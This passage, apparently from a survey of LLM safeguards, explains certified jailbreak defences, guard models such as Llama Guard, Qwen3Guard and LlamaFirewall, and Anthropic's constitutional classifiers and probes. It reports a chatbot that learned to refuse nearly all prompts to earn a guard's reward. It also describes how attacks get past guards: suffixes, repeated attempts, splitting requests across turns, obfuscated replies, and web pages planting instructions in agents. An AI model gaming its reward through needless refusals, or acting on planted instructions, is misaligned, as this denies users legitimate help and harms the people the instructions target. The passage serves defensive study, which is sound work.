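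| Copies (N) | Exact formula | Lin and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | impossible (above 1) |
| 6 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The bound is true but of little practical use, because a computer can evaluate the exact formula instantly. With two copies, a setting Lin and colleagues recommend for speed, the bound cannot guarantee a defence success probability above about 63%, however high α is.

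Lin and colleagues then relate α to q, the share of the prompt that the defence alters. They assume α(q) ≥ α(0) + L·q, where L is a constant. If the unaltered attack always works, α(0) is 0. In that case, with L = 5, ten copies and ε = 0.05, the operator would have to alter about 18% of the prompt.

Lin and colleagues call L a Lipschitz constant, but the usual Lipschitz condition limits how fast a quantity can change, whereas they assume that refusals rise at least in proportion to the amount of alteration. This cannot hold for every q, because α cannot exceed 1, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra's curves flatten well before that. Lin and colleagues also don't measure L for any attack, so an operator cannot use the formula to choose a value for q.

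The same assumption underlies their explanation of why repairing an altered prompt improves the defence. They argue that the repair changes the prompt further and so has the same effect as a larger q. But when they plotted how far each prompt had moved in the model's internal representation, the attacks that their defence stopped had moved less than the attacks that got through. Although distance in that representation is not the same as the number of altered characters, the plot does not support the idea that more change means more protection.

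### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a method that requires no assumption about fragility. It is an input guard built around a safety filter, which is any program that labels a text harmful or safe. In the version for suffix attacks, erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then removes up to d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each removal. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

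Suppose a user adds a 15-token suffix to a harmful request, and d is 20. After 15 removals, the filter checks the original request. If it classifies that request as harmful, the attack fails whatever the 15 tokens were. Erase-and-check is therefore guaranteed to detect harmful prompts with a suffix of up to d tokens at least as often as the filter detects the same prompts without one.

Testing the filter on plain harmful requests is therefore enough to measure the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 requests, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, detected all 120 requests in its test. A 12-token suffix optimised against DistilBERT on its own reduced its detection rate to zero, but inside erase-and-check it has a certified detection rate of 100% on the same test requests.

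The certificate is still only as reliable as the filter. A filter that catches all 120 test requests could still miss up to about 2.5% of requests, even ones very similar to those in the test. DistilBERT's training examples also came from the same collection as its test requests. Robey and colleagues criticise that collection as repetitive because 24 of its 520 requests are on almost exactly the same topic.

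Each extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. Erase-and-check rejected far fewer in experiments that removed up to 20 tokens, passing 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT, which was trained on shortened harmless prompts as well as whole ones. But ChatGPT had written those prompts for the experiment, and in Lin and colleagues' comparison, erase-and-check roughly halved Vicuna's accuracy at following instructions.

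The cost depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 30-token prompt, the number of shortened versions to check is:

- 20 for a suffix of up to 20 tokens
- 410 for a single block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in the prompt
- about 768,000 for just six tokens scattered throughout the prompt

In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, checking a prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds, while checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. For suffix attacks, they also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This detected over 90% of the attacks in less than 0.03 seconds, but it has no certificate, because it may skip the version with exactly the attack's tokens removed.

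The guarantee covers tokens added to a request, so it does not extend to fluent attacks, which reword the request. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the attack that mixes several jailbreak strategies succeeded against erase-and-check 40% of the time on GPT-3.5. Even suffix attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time on Qwen2.5. This does not contradict the theorem, since the filter may have missed the plain requests or the suffixes may have been longer than d.

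### Repeated attempts, judge errors and longer conversations

The smoothing formulas give the chance of stopping a single attempt. SmoothLLM makes new random changes each time, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when an attacker sends it again. If the defence has a 99.4% chance of stopping each attempt, 100 attempts have about a 45% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. At the 95% in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, a harmful reply is more likely than not within 14 attempts. An operator could reduce this risk by limiting repeated prompts, but that is a separate safeguard. Erase-and-check does not have this weakness if its filter always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

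The formulas also assume that the judge marks replies correctly. If the judge marks a harmful reply as harmless, SmoothLLM can release that reply and the formulas still count it as a successful defence. The certified probability is therefore the chance that SmoothLLM returns a reply the judge marks as harmless, and an operator has to measure the judge's errors separately.

Each proof covers one prompt to one model. An attacker can instead spread a harmful request over several messages, none of which has to contain a suffix or be recognisably harmful. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite earlier work in which manipulation over several turns raised attack success rates by up to 32 percentage points.

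## How do guard models such as Llama Guard judge prompts and replies?

Erase-and-check is only as reliable as its safety filter, and SmoothLLM's vote depends in the same way on its judge. A guard model can serve as the filter or the judge, or it can work alone, checking prompts or replies.

The first chatbot operators could use filters built for websites, such as the Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that these filters suited chatbots poorly because they applied the same standard to both sides of a conversation, although users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly give it. They added that operators could not change the filters' policies or retrain them. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 as an alternative that anyone could download and adapt. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a newer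 guard, credits Llama Guard with establishing the practice of using a language model to check text against a list of risks.

### Inside the first Llama Guard

Llama Guard is a version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, that Meta's researchers trained further on labelled conversations. It still works as a language model, in that it receives a text and continues it. The operator's software builds that text from a template with four parts:

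1. an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's
2. a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what is and isn't acceptable in each
3. the conversation, which may be a single prompt
4. the format of the answer, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the violated categories on the second

The original list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The weapons category covers statements that could help people acquire, make or use guns, explosives or chemical weapons illegally. Criminal planning covers crimes that fit no other category, such as theft. Under the self-harm category, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources counts as unsafe, even a supportive one.

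The instruction in the first part lets one model judge both prompts and replies. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct label is "safe" for the user's message and "unsafe", under criminal planning, for the chatbot's reply.

### A borderline question and its score

Suppose a user asks, "Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix?" The software puts the question into the template, with the instruction to check the user's messages. The closest category is weapons, because its description includes chemical weapons. The right label is "safe", because the question is about safety at home and isn't a request for help making a weapon. But it shares words with harmful requests, which can lower the probability the guard assigns to "safe".

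The uncertainty appears in the probabilities for the first token of the answer. A language model computes a number for every token it could write next and converts these numbers into probabilities. If u is the number for "unsafe", s is the number for "safe", and all other tokens are negligible, then

probability of "unsafe" = 1 / (1 + e^(s − u))

This probability is the guard's score. If s exceeds u by 0.85, the score is about 0.30. The most probable first word is then "safe", so software that checks only this word lets the question through. Checking only the word is the same as setting a threshold of 0.5 on the score.

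An operator might lower the threshold to 0.25 to catch disguised harmful requests, but this would also block the harmless question about cleaners, which is a false refusal. If a disguised request scores 0.40, a threshold of 0.35 stops it and still lets the question through. If it scores 0.28, any threshold that stops it also stops the question. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better guard can reduce both.

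If the question passes, the chatbot answers it, and the software can run Llama Guard again with an instruction to check the reply. A reply that warns which products to keep apart should get a low score.

### Training data and early results

Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a collection that Anthropic had published for harmlessness research. A Llama model wrote replies to them, both cooperative answers and refusals. Meta's red team, which looks for weaknesses in models, then labelled 13,997 prompts and their replies. Three quarters became training data and the rest a test set. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and only 89 on self-harm.

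The researchers measured performance by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. A perfect guard scores 1, and one that guesses at random gets a score equal to the share of harmful texts in the test set.

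On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for replies, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation tool. Much of this lead arises because the test's labels follow Llama Guard's categories, and OpenAI's tool had no category for guns or drugs. On 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's tool 0.856. The fairest comparison is on ToxicChat, about 10,000 samples from real chatbot use that neither tool was trained on. Llama Guard scored 0.626 there and OpenAI's tool 0.588. Newer guards have since replaced both tools, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

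At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard had a recall of 86.4% and a precision of 88.0% for prompts on Meta's test set. Nearly half the prompts in that set were harmful, which implies that Llama Guard flagged about 11% of the safe ones. If only one prompt in every hundred were harmful, the same error rates would make more than nine in ten flagged prompts harmless, so precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many innocent users a guard will block. The safe prompts in the test came from a collection about harmful behaviour and were probably harder to judge than ordinary questions, so Llama Guard may wrongly flag a smaller share of safe prompts in ordinary use.

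### Changing the categories without retraining

Because the categories are part of the template, an operator can edit them. A pharmacy could remove controlled substances from the list so that its chatbot can discuss them. This works only if the guard ignores harms that the list leaves out, and Inan and colleagues trained it to do so. In some training examples, they removed categories that the text did not violate. In others, they removed every category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering so that the guard could not memorise what each number meant.

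Llama Guard's developers reused OpenAI's labelled prompts to test whether the model could adopt a new policy. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own six categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the template. Adding two to four examples of each category raised the score to 0.872, slightly better than OpenAI's own tool. These gains are small. Llama Guard had already done well with its own categories, so the two policies must overlap considerably, and the test doesn't show how it would handle a very different policy. It did less well when it had to name the right category, partly because OpenAI's list separates kinds of hate and violence that Llama Guard's list combines.

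Retraining had a larger effect. After training on 20% of the ToxicChat training examples, Llama Guard did about as well on the ToxicChat test as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of them. Its earlier training on one policy evidently helped it learn another.

### Later versions of Llama Guard

Meta's later releases extended the same design to more kinds of content. Llama Guard 2, from 2024, is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), its categories follow a list from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes shared tests for AI. Llama Guard 3 covers eight languages. It was also the first to include an agent's calls to search and code tools, which OpenRouter's catalogue page *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists among its uses. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* describes a larger version that judges prompts containing an image and the text replies to them.

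Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, combines these abilities in one model with 12 billion parameters and accepts several images at once. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists it as its latest safeguard model. Its 14 categories include defamation, elections, intellectual property and the abuse of tools that run code. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, which divides part of its work among 16 specialised sub-networks and one shared one. Meta removed the specialised sub-networks and trained the rest as a guard small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

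Meta's public description of the model, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, reports that in an internal test Llama Guard 4 flagged 69% of harmful replies in English and 11% of harmless ones. In seven other languages, it flagged 43% of harmful replies and 3% of harmless ones. It flagged 41% of harmful prompts with a single image. Meta reports that it matches or exceeds Llama Guard 3 overall, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives it lower scores than Llama Guard 3. The team used the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). On English prompts, Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9 out of 100 and Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.4. On replies, they averaged 67.5 and 70.7. The Qwen team was promoting a rival guard, but it had no obvious reason to favour the older Llama Guard over the newer one. The disagreement more likely comes from the test sets, which follow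 different policies.

Meta also compares guarding a chatbot's input with guarding its output. An input guard stops a harmful request before the chatbot processes it, which saves computation. An output guard lets the chatbot respond to a harmful request and blocks the reply only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more harmful replies than output filtering, but it also caused more refusals.

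### Small detectors and LlamaFirewall

Running a second model with billions of parameters on every message takes a lot of compute. PromptGuard is much smaller because it has a narrower task. It detects the techniques of a jailbreak or prompt injection, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, but does not assess whether the subject is harmful. A plain request for something dangerous may therefore pass PromptGuard, so a guard such as Llama Guard is still needed to catch it.

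*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) introduced PromptGuard 2, which has an 86-million-parameter version and a 22-million-parameter version. It produces a score directly instead of writing an answer. On one data-centre processor, the larger version took 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens and the smaller took 19.

The first version of PromptGuard tried to detect any text that might divert a model from its task. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. The second version looks only for explicit attack techniques. Averaged over all thresholds, the two versions were almost equally good at separating attacks from harmless English text, with scores of 0.987 and 0.980 out of 1. But when the researchers set the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless texts, the kind of setting an operator would use, the first version detected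 21.2% of attacks and the larger model of the second version detected 97.5%. These results come from a private Meta test set, so others can't easily repeat them.

PromptGuard 2 is part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's package for protecting agents. Meta released the package together with Llama Guard 4, according to SecurityWeek. Its other main parts are CodeShield and AlignmentCheck. CodeShield checks code that an agent has written for known security flaws. In a test on labelled code samples, 96% of its warnings were correct and it found 79% of the insecure code. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to compare an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request.

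In the office trip example, PromptGuard 2 would scan each hotel website before the researcher agent read it. If a hidden instruction got through and the agent began to collect employees' personal details, AlignmentCheck could detect that this was unrelated to finding hotels and stop the agent.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested both parts on records of agents performing the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks the agents completed.

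| Protection | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks than PromptGuard 2, but it was much slower and interrupted more legitimate tasks. The records all contained the same type of attack, and the agents had produced them before the guards were in place, so attackers could not adapt to them. Chennabasappa and colleagues call LlamaFirewall a system-level framework because it covers an agent's tools and code as well as its conversation. It checks one agent at a time, and none of its parts compares what different agents send each other.

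### Refusals and yes-or-no questions

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) identified two weaknesses in the guards of the time. The guards handled plain harmful requests fairly well but often misjudged jailbreaks. They also could not reliably detect refusals, which an operator needs to count to find out whether a chatbot is too cautious. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), a guard that looks only for harm would label both a correct answer and a needless refusal "safe".

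WildGuard judges separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Rao and colleagues trained it on about 87,000 examples. They included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones or are written in the style of a jailbreak, so that alarming words or an odd format alone would not trigger the guard. WildGuard scored an F1 of 92.8 at detecting refusals, compared with 64.1 for Llama Guard 2. The comparison is biased towards WildGuard, because Llama Guard 2 has no label for refusals and the researchers had to count every "safe" reply as a refusal.

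An experiment by the Qwen team shows why the third verdict is useful. The team trained a small chatbot by rewarding it for every reply that the team's guard labelled safe. The chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, because refusing was an easy way to earn the reward. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. WildGuard still rated 98.1% of the replies safe, although a larger general-purpose model rated 86.5% safe.

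Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian differ from Llama Guard mainly in how they give a verdict. *DARWIN* (2026), which tests several guards, reads ShieldGemma's verdict by comparing the probabilities that the next token is "Yes" (unsafe) or "No". Granite Guardian 4.1 gives a yes-or-no score for a chosen criterion, such as harm. *DARWIN* also tests YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard from Alibaba that first gives a risk category and can then write an explanation. An operator who needs speed can skip the explanation.

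### Three labels and unfinished replies

Two well-made guard models can label the same text differently because their operators have different rules. In addition to "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. An operator can run the model in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe.

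The team had few examples of controversial texts, so it used disagreement between models to find more. It split its training data in two and trained two models on each half, varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one strict and the other lenient. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen. If the strict model labelled a text unsafe and the lenient one labelled it safe, the team labelled the text "controversial".

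The choice of mode makes a large difference. On Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, the version with 4 billion parameters had an F1 of 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive set, it had 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. The largest Qwen3Guard has a reported average of 90.0 on English prompts, but the team obtained it by choosing the better mode for each test. In either mode alone, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard model with one setting. The higher figure is relevant to operators who know which policy applies and can choose the mode to match, but it assumes that they always choose correctly.

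Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version. Chatbots usually show a reply as they write it, so a guard that waits for the end may act after the user has read something harmful. An ordinary guard can check the unfinished reply at intervals, but it has to start again each time, so checking a 320-token reply every 32 tokens means processing 1,760 tokens in total. The streaming version processes each token once. Small classifiers attached to its last layer label the prompt and then each token of the reply, and the guard raises an alarm when two tokens in a row are labelled unsafe or controversial.

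To train this version, the Qwen team needed to know where each harmful reply became harmful. For every token in a reply, the team kept only the text up to that point and had several language models write continuations. It marked the token as a possible start of the harmful part if the ordinary Qwen3Guard labelled at least 85% of the completed replies unsafe or controversial. A harmless opening can also lead to harmful continuations, so a larger model then checked whether the text so far was already unsafe. The team used the first token that passed both tests as the start of the harmful part.

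In about 86% of 813 test replies, the guard raised its first alarm in the sentence that human readers had marked. Detection was harder when a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the guard caught only about two thirds of those cases within 128 tokens. The streaming version's overall accuracy was about two points lower than the ordinary version's, because it has to judge each token without seeing the rest of the reply.

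### Guards that read the operator's policy

Llama Guard can accept new categories, but it was trained to judge text under one particular policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for operators who want to write their own policies. The operator supplies a policy and a text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating, a category no general guard would have. The operator can read the reasoning, and can revise the policy without collecting new examples or retraining the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to write a policy and how long to make it.

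OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b labelled a text correctly under several policies at once 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a much more capable general model, and 32.5% for the model it was trained from. These figures look low because one mistake under any policy makes the whole answer wrong. A guard that was right 86% of the time under each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

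The reasoning in gpt-oss-safeguard also takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, called Safety Reasoner, and has smaller, faster classifiers select the texts it should examine. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. A model that reads a policy is therefore most useful when the rules change often or examples are scarce. Its written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the operator's policy, so it is not a reliable record of why a text was blocked.

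An operator can turn a general-purpose model into a guard with a system prompt alone. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes a method that generates a fixed pool of candidate system prompts and certifies, with a statistical guarantee, those that keep the risk of error within a set limit. It weights missed harm and false refusals differently because their consequences differ. If none of the candidates is good enough, the method cannot produce a better one.

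The next table compares the main designs. Sizes are in parameters.

| Guard | What it reads | What it returns | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Category list and conversation | Safe or unsafe, with categories | 7 billion | December 2023 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts and replies | Safe or unsafe, with categories | 8 billion | 2024 |
| WildGuard | Prompts and replies | Harm in prompt, harm in reply, refusal | 7 billion | June 2024 |
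| ShieldGemma | Prompts and replies | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | 9 or 27 billion | 2024 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text in eight languages, some tool calls; images in one version | Safe or unsafe, with categories | 8 or 11 billion | 2024 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text and several images | Safe or unsafe, with categories | 12 billion | April 2025 |
| PromptGuard 2 | Prompts, web pages, tool outputs | Score for attack techniques | 22 or 86 million | April 2025 |
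| AlignmentCheck | One agent's reasoning and actions, and the user's request | Warning that the agent has left its task | Depends on the model used | April 2025 |
| Qwen3Guard | Prompts and replies, whole or in progress | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with categories | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | October 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Operator's policy and a text | Reasoning and a verdict | 20 or 120 billion | October 2025 |
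| Granite Guardian 4.1 | A text and a criterion | Yes or no | 8 billion | By July 2026 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Prompts and replies; operator may define categories | Risk category, then an explanation | 8 billion | 2026 |

The newest guards are more specialised. *UniGuard* (2026) compares a small general guard with separate ones for chats, records of an agent's actions and written policies. Few guards can yet sort prompts into categories that the user defines, and only four of those compared in *TRACE* (2026) could do so.

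### Judgements that need context

A guard can judge a reply such as "Yes, twice a day" only if the software gives it the question too, as Llama Guard's template allows. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that guards are especially likely to misjudge ambiguous or context-dependent inputs.

Other judgements need facts from outside the conversation. A statement is defamatory only if it is false, and a guard cannot tell from the wording whether it is. Meta names defamation, intellectual property and elections as categories where Llama Guard 4 may need current knowledge that it doesn't have. It recommends more complex systems for operators who care a great deal about these categories.

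People also disagree about what counts as harmful. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuard's test set. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.55 on whether prompts were harmful, 0.50 on whether replies were harmful, and 0.72 on whether replies were refusals. More context would settle some of these disagreements, but others come from different views of what a chatbot should be allowed to say, which only a policy can settle.

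A guard can judge only what the software includes in its input. If a user splits a harmful project into innocent questions and asks them in separate conversations, a guard that receives one conversation at a time never receives the whole project. Similarly, in the office example, a guard on the executor agent might receive an instruction to pay a hotel deposit into a certain account. The instruction is polite, lawful and relevant to the task. If the account number came from a planted web page that only the researcher agent read, nothing in the executor's input shows it.

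## How do AI companies guard their own models with classifiers?

Llama Guard and similar classifiers cover many kinds of harm, and anyone can download them. The companies behind the most capable models also train private classifiers for a few severe dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Because these companies run the models themselves, they can monitor the models' activations as well as the text, and they can act against accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers.

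### Training classifiers from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) presented Anthropic's first system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks. Someone without scientific training who was trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to many questions, and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on only one question would help them little, but a universal one would have much the same effect as removing the model's safeguards.

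The developer first writes a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. The one for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the list of permitted subjects, the classifiers would block harmless questions more often.

The developer then uses language models to turn the constitution into training data.

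1. A model without safety training writes questions in every category, with both harmful and harmless replies.
2. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. The developer translates and paraphrases the examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model writes further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
5. The developer adds harmless material from contractors, so that the classifiers also learn from ordinary questions.

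To cover a new danger, the developer can change the constitution and generate new data.

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier works while the model is writing, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply at that point. Training makes this quantity small:

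λ · L + Σ B(y, pₜ), summed over every token t

Here y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the estimate of y after t tokens. B is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L is the usual penalty for poor next-token prediction, which helps keep training stable, and λ sets its weight. During training, the developer gradually replaces pₜ with the highest estimate so far, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop.

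### Three tests of the first generation

Anthropic reported three separate tests of this design, with different classifiers or different attackers.

The prototype used large classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and about 183 actively took part. Their task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000 a report. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic usually cites "over 3,000 hours".

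None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When the researchers required a similar level of detail, the best report answered five. Many of the partial successes exploited the automatic grading, for instance with very long replies that scored points because of their length. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a software error that released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

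The improved version used smaller classifiers, made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with synthetic attacks instead of human attackers. According to Anthropic's announcement (2025), 86% of 10,000 such attacks succeeded against the model alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was small partly because the constitution covered such a narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved methods to the prototype's wider constitution, the classifiers wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic.

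In the third test, a public challenge in February 2025, participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total, less than the estimated effort against the prototype. The prototype's results are therefore weak evidence of how well a more usable system would resist jailbreaks.

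Participants in the challenge had an automatic grader to check whether a reply was detailed enough, and a real attacker would not have one. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could update them after a successful attack.

### Judging a reply in its context

Further testing revealed two classes of attack that the pair of classifiers often missed. Cunningham and colleagues call them reconstruction attacks, which scatter a harmful request among harmless material, and output obfuscation attacks, which make the model disguise its reply. In both cases, the harm may be apparent only when the prompt and reply are read together. For example, if the prompt explains that an innocent word stands for a dangerous chemical, a classifier that reads only the reply cannot decode it.

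These attacks make the model less capable as well as less safe. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked in plain language, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were more worried than reassured by these results, because the gap between the two attacks meant that an attacker could probably find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

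Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then the reply in batches of tokens, reading each batch together with the whole conversation before it. Anthropic's existing input classifier could do this without further training. The change increased the compute used by the safeguards by about 50%, because the larger of the two classifiers now had to process the replies too.

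Anthropic compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning single attacks that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, but this could easily be luck, since the old rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. The attackers also found four universal jailbreaks against the older pair, after 27 hours of work on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

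### Passing suspicious conversations to a second stage

To reduce the cost of running classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two in a cascade. A small one checks every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because they only lead to a second check. If it flags a question about mixing household cleaners, the larger classifier can still let the answer through.

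In the first version of the cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore needed about 43% of the compute required to run the large classifier on all traffic, with 33% for the first stage and 10% for the second. The exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the cascade, but a newer model and better engineering had already produced a threefold saving before the cascade was added.

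Attackers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and none of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak therefore shows only that the participants did not find one with the time and tools they had.

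### Using the model's activations

The next saving came from linear probes. At each token, a probe multiplies the model's activations by a list of learned weights and adds the results, which gives a score:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ contains the activations from every layer of the model at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means "probably harmful". The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

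Two changes to the training made the probes much more accurate. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not set off an alarm. They also weighted the penalty for mistakes towards the tokens with the highest averaged scores, z̄:

weight of token t = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ), summed over all tokens s

The weighting compensates for labels that cover whole conversations rather than single tokens. Suppose two replies open with the same advice on storing cleaning products, but only one goes on to something dangerous. The opening is then labelled harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other, and ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for it towards 50%. With τ set to 1, a token in the opening with a score of −4 gets less than a thousandth of the weight of a later token with a score of 3, so the probe can learn that the opening is harmless.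 In a harmless conversation, a token wrongly given a high score gets nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly.

A probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks, nearly matching a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

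Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's internal states should be much harder for attackers to manipulate than its replies. Circuit breakers relied on a similar assumption, and Nasr and colleagues defeated them with a trained attacker, so this claim needs testing against attacks aimed at the probe that reads those states.

In the system Anthropic presented in January 2026, a probe monitors every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares this system with its predecessors, using figures from Cunningham and colleagues, with costs relative to the older pair of classifiers.

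| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports that the system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. It uses about 29 times less than the older pair of classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the new system needs roughly 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.0.

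Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38-point increase of early 2025. Compared with the older pair in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the drop is about a third, and the two systems in between refused slightly less than the new one. The 0.05% rate comes from a month of real traffic and includes correct refusals.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

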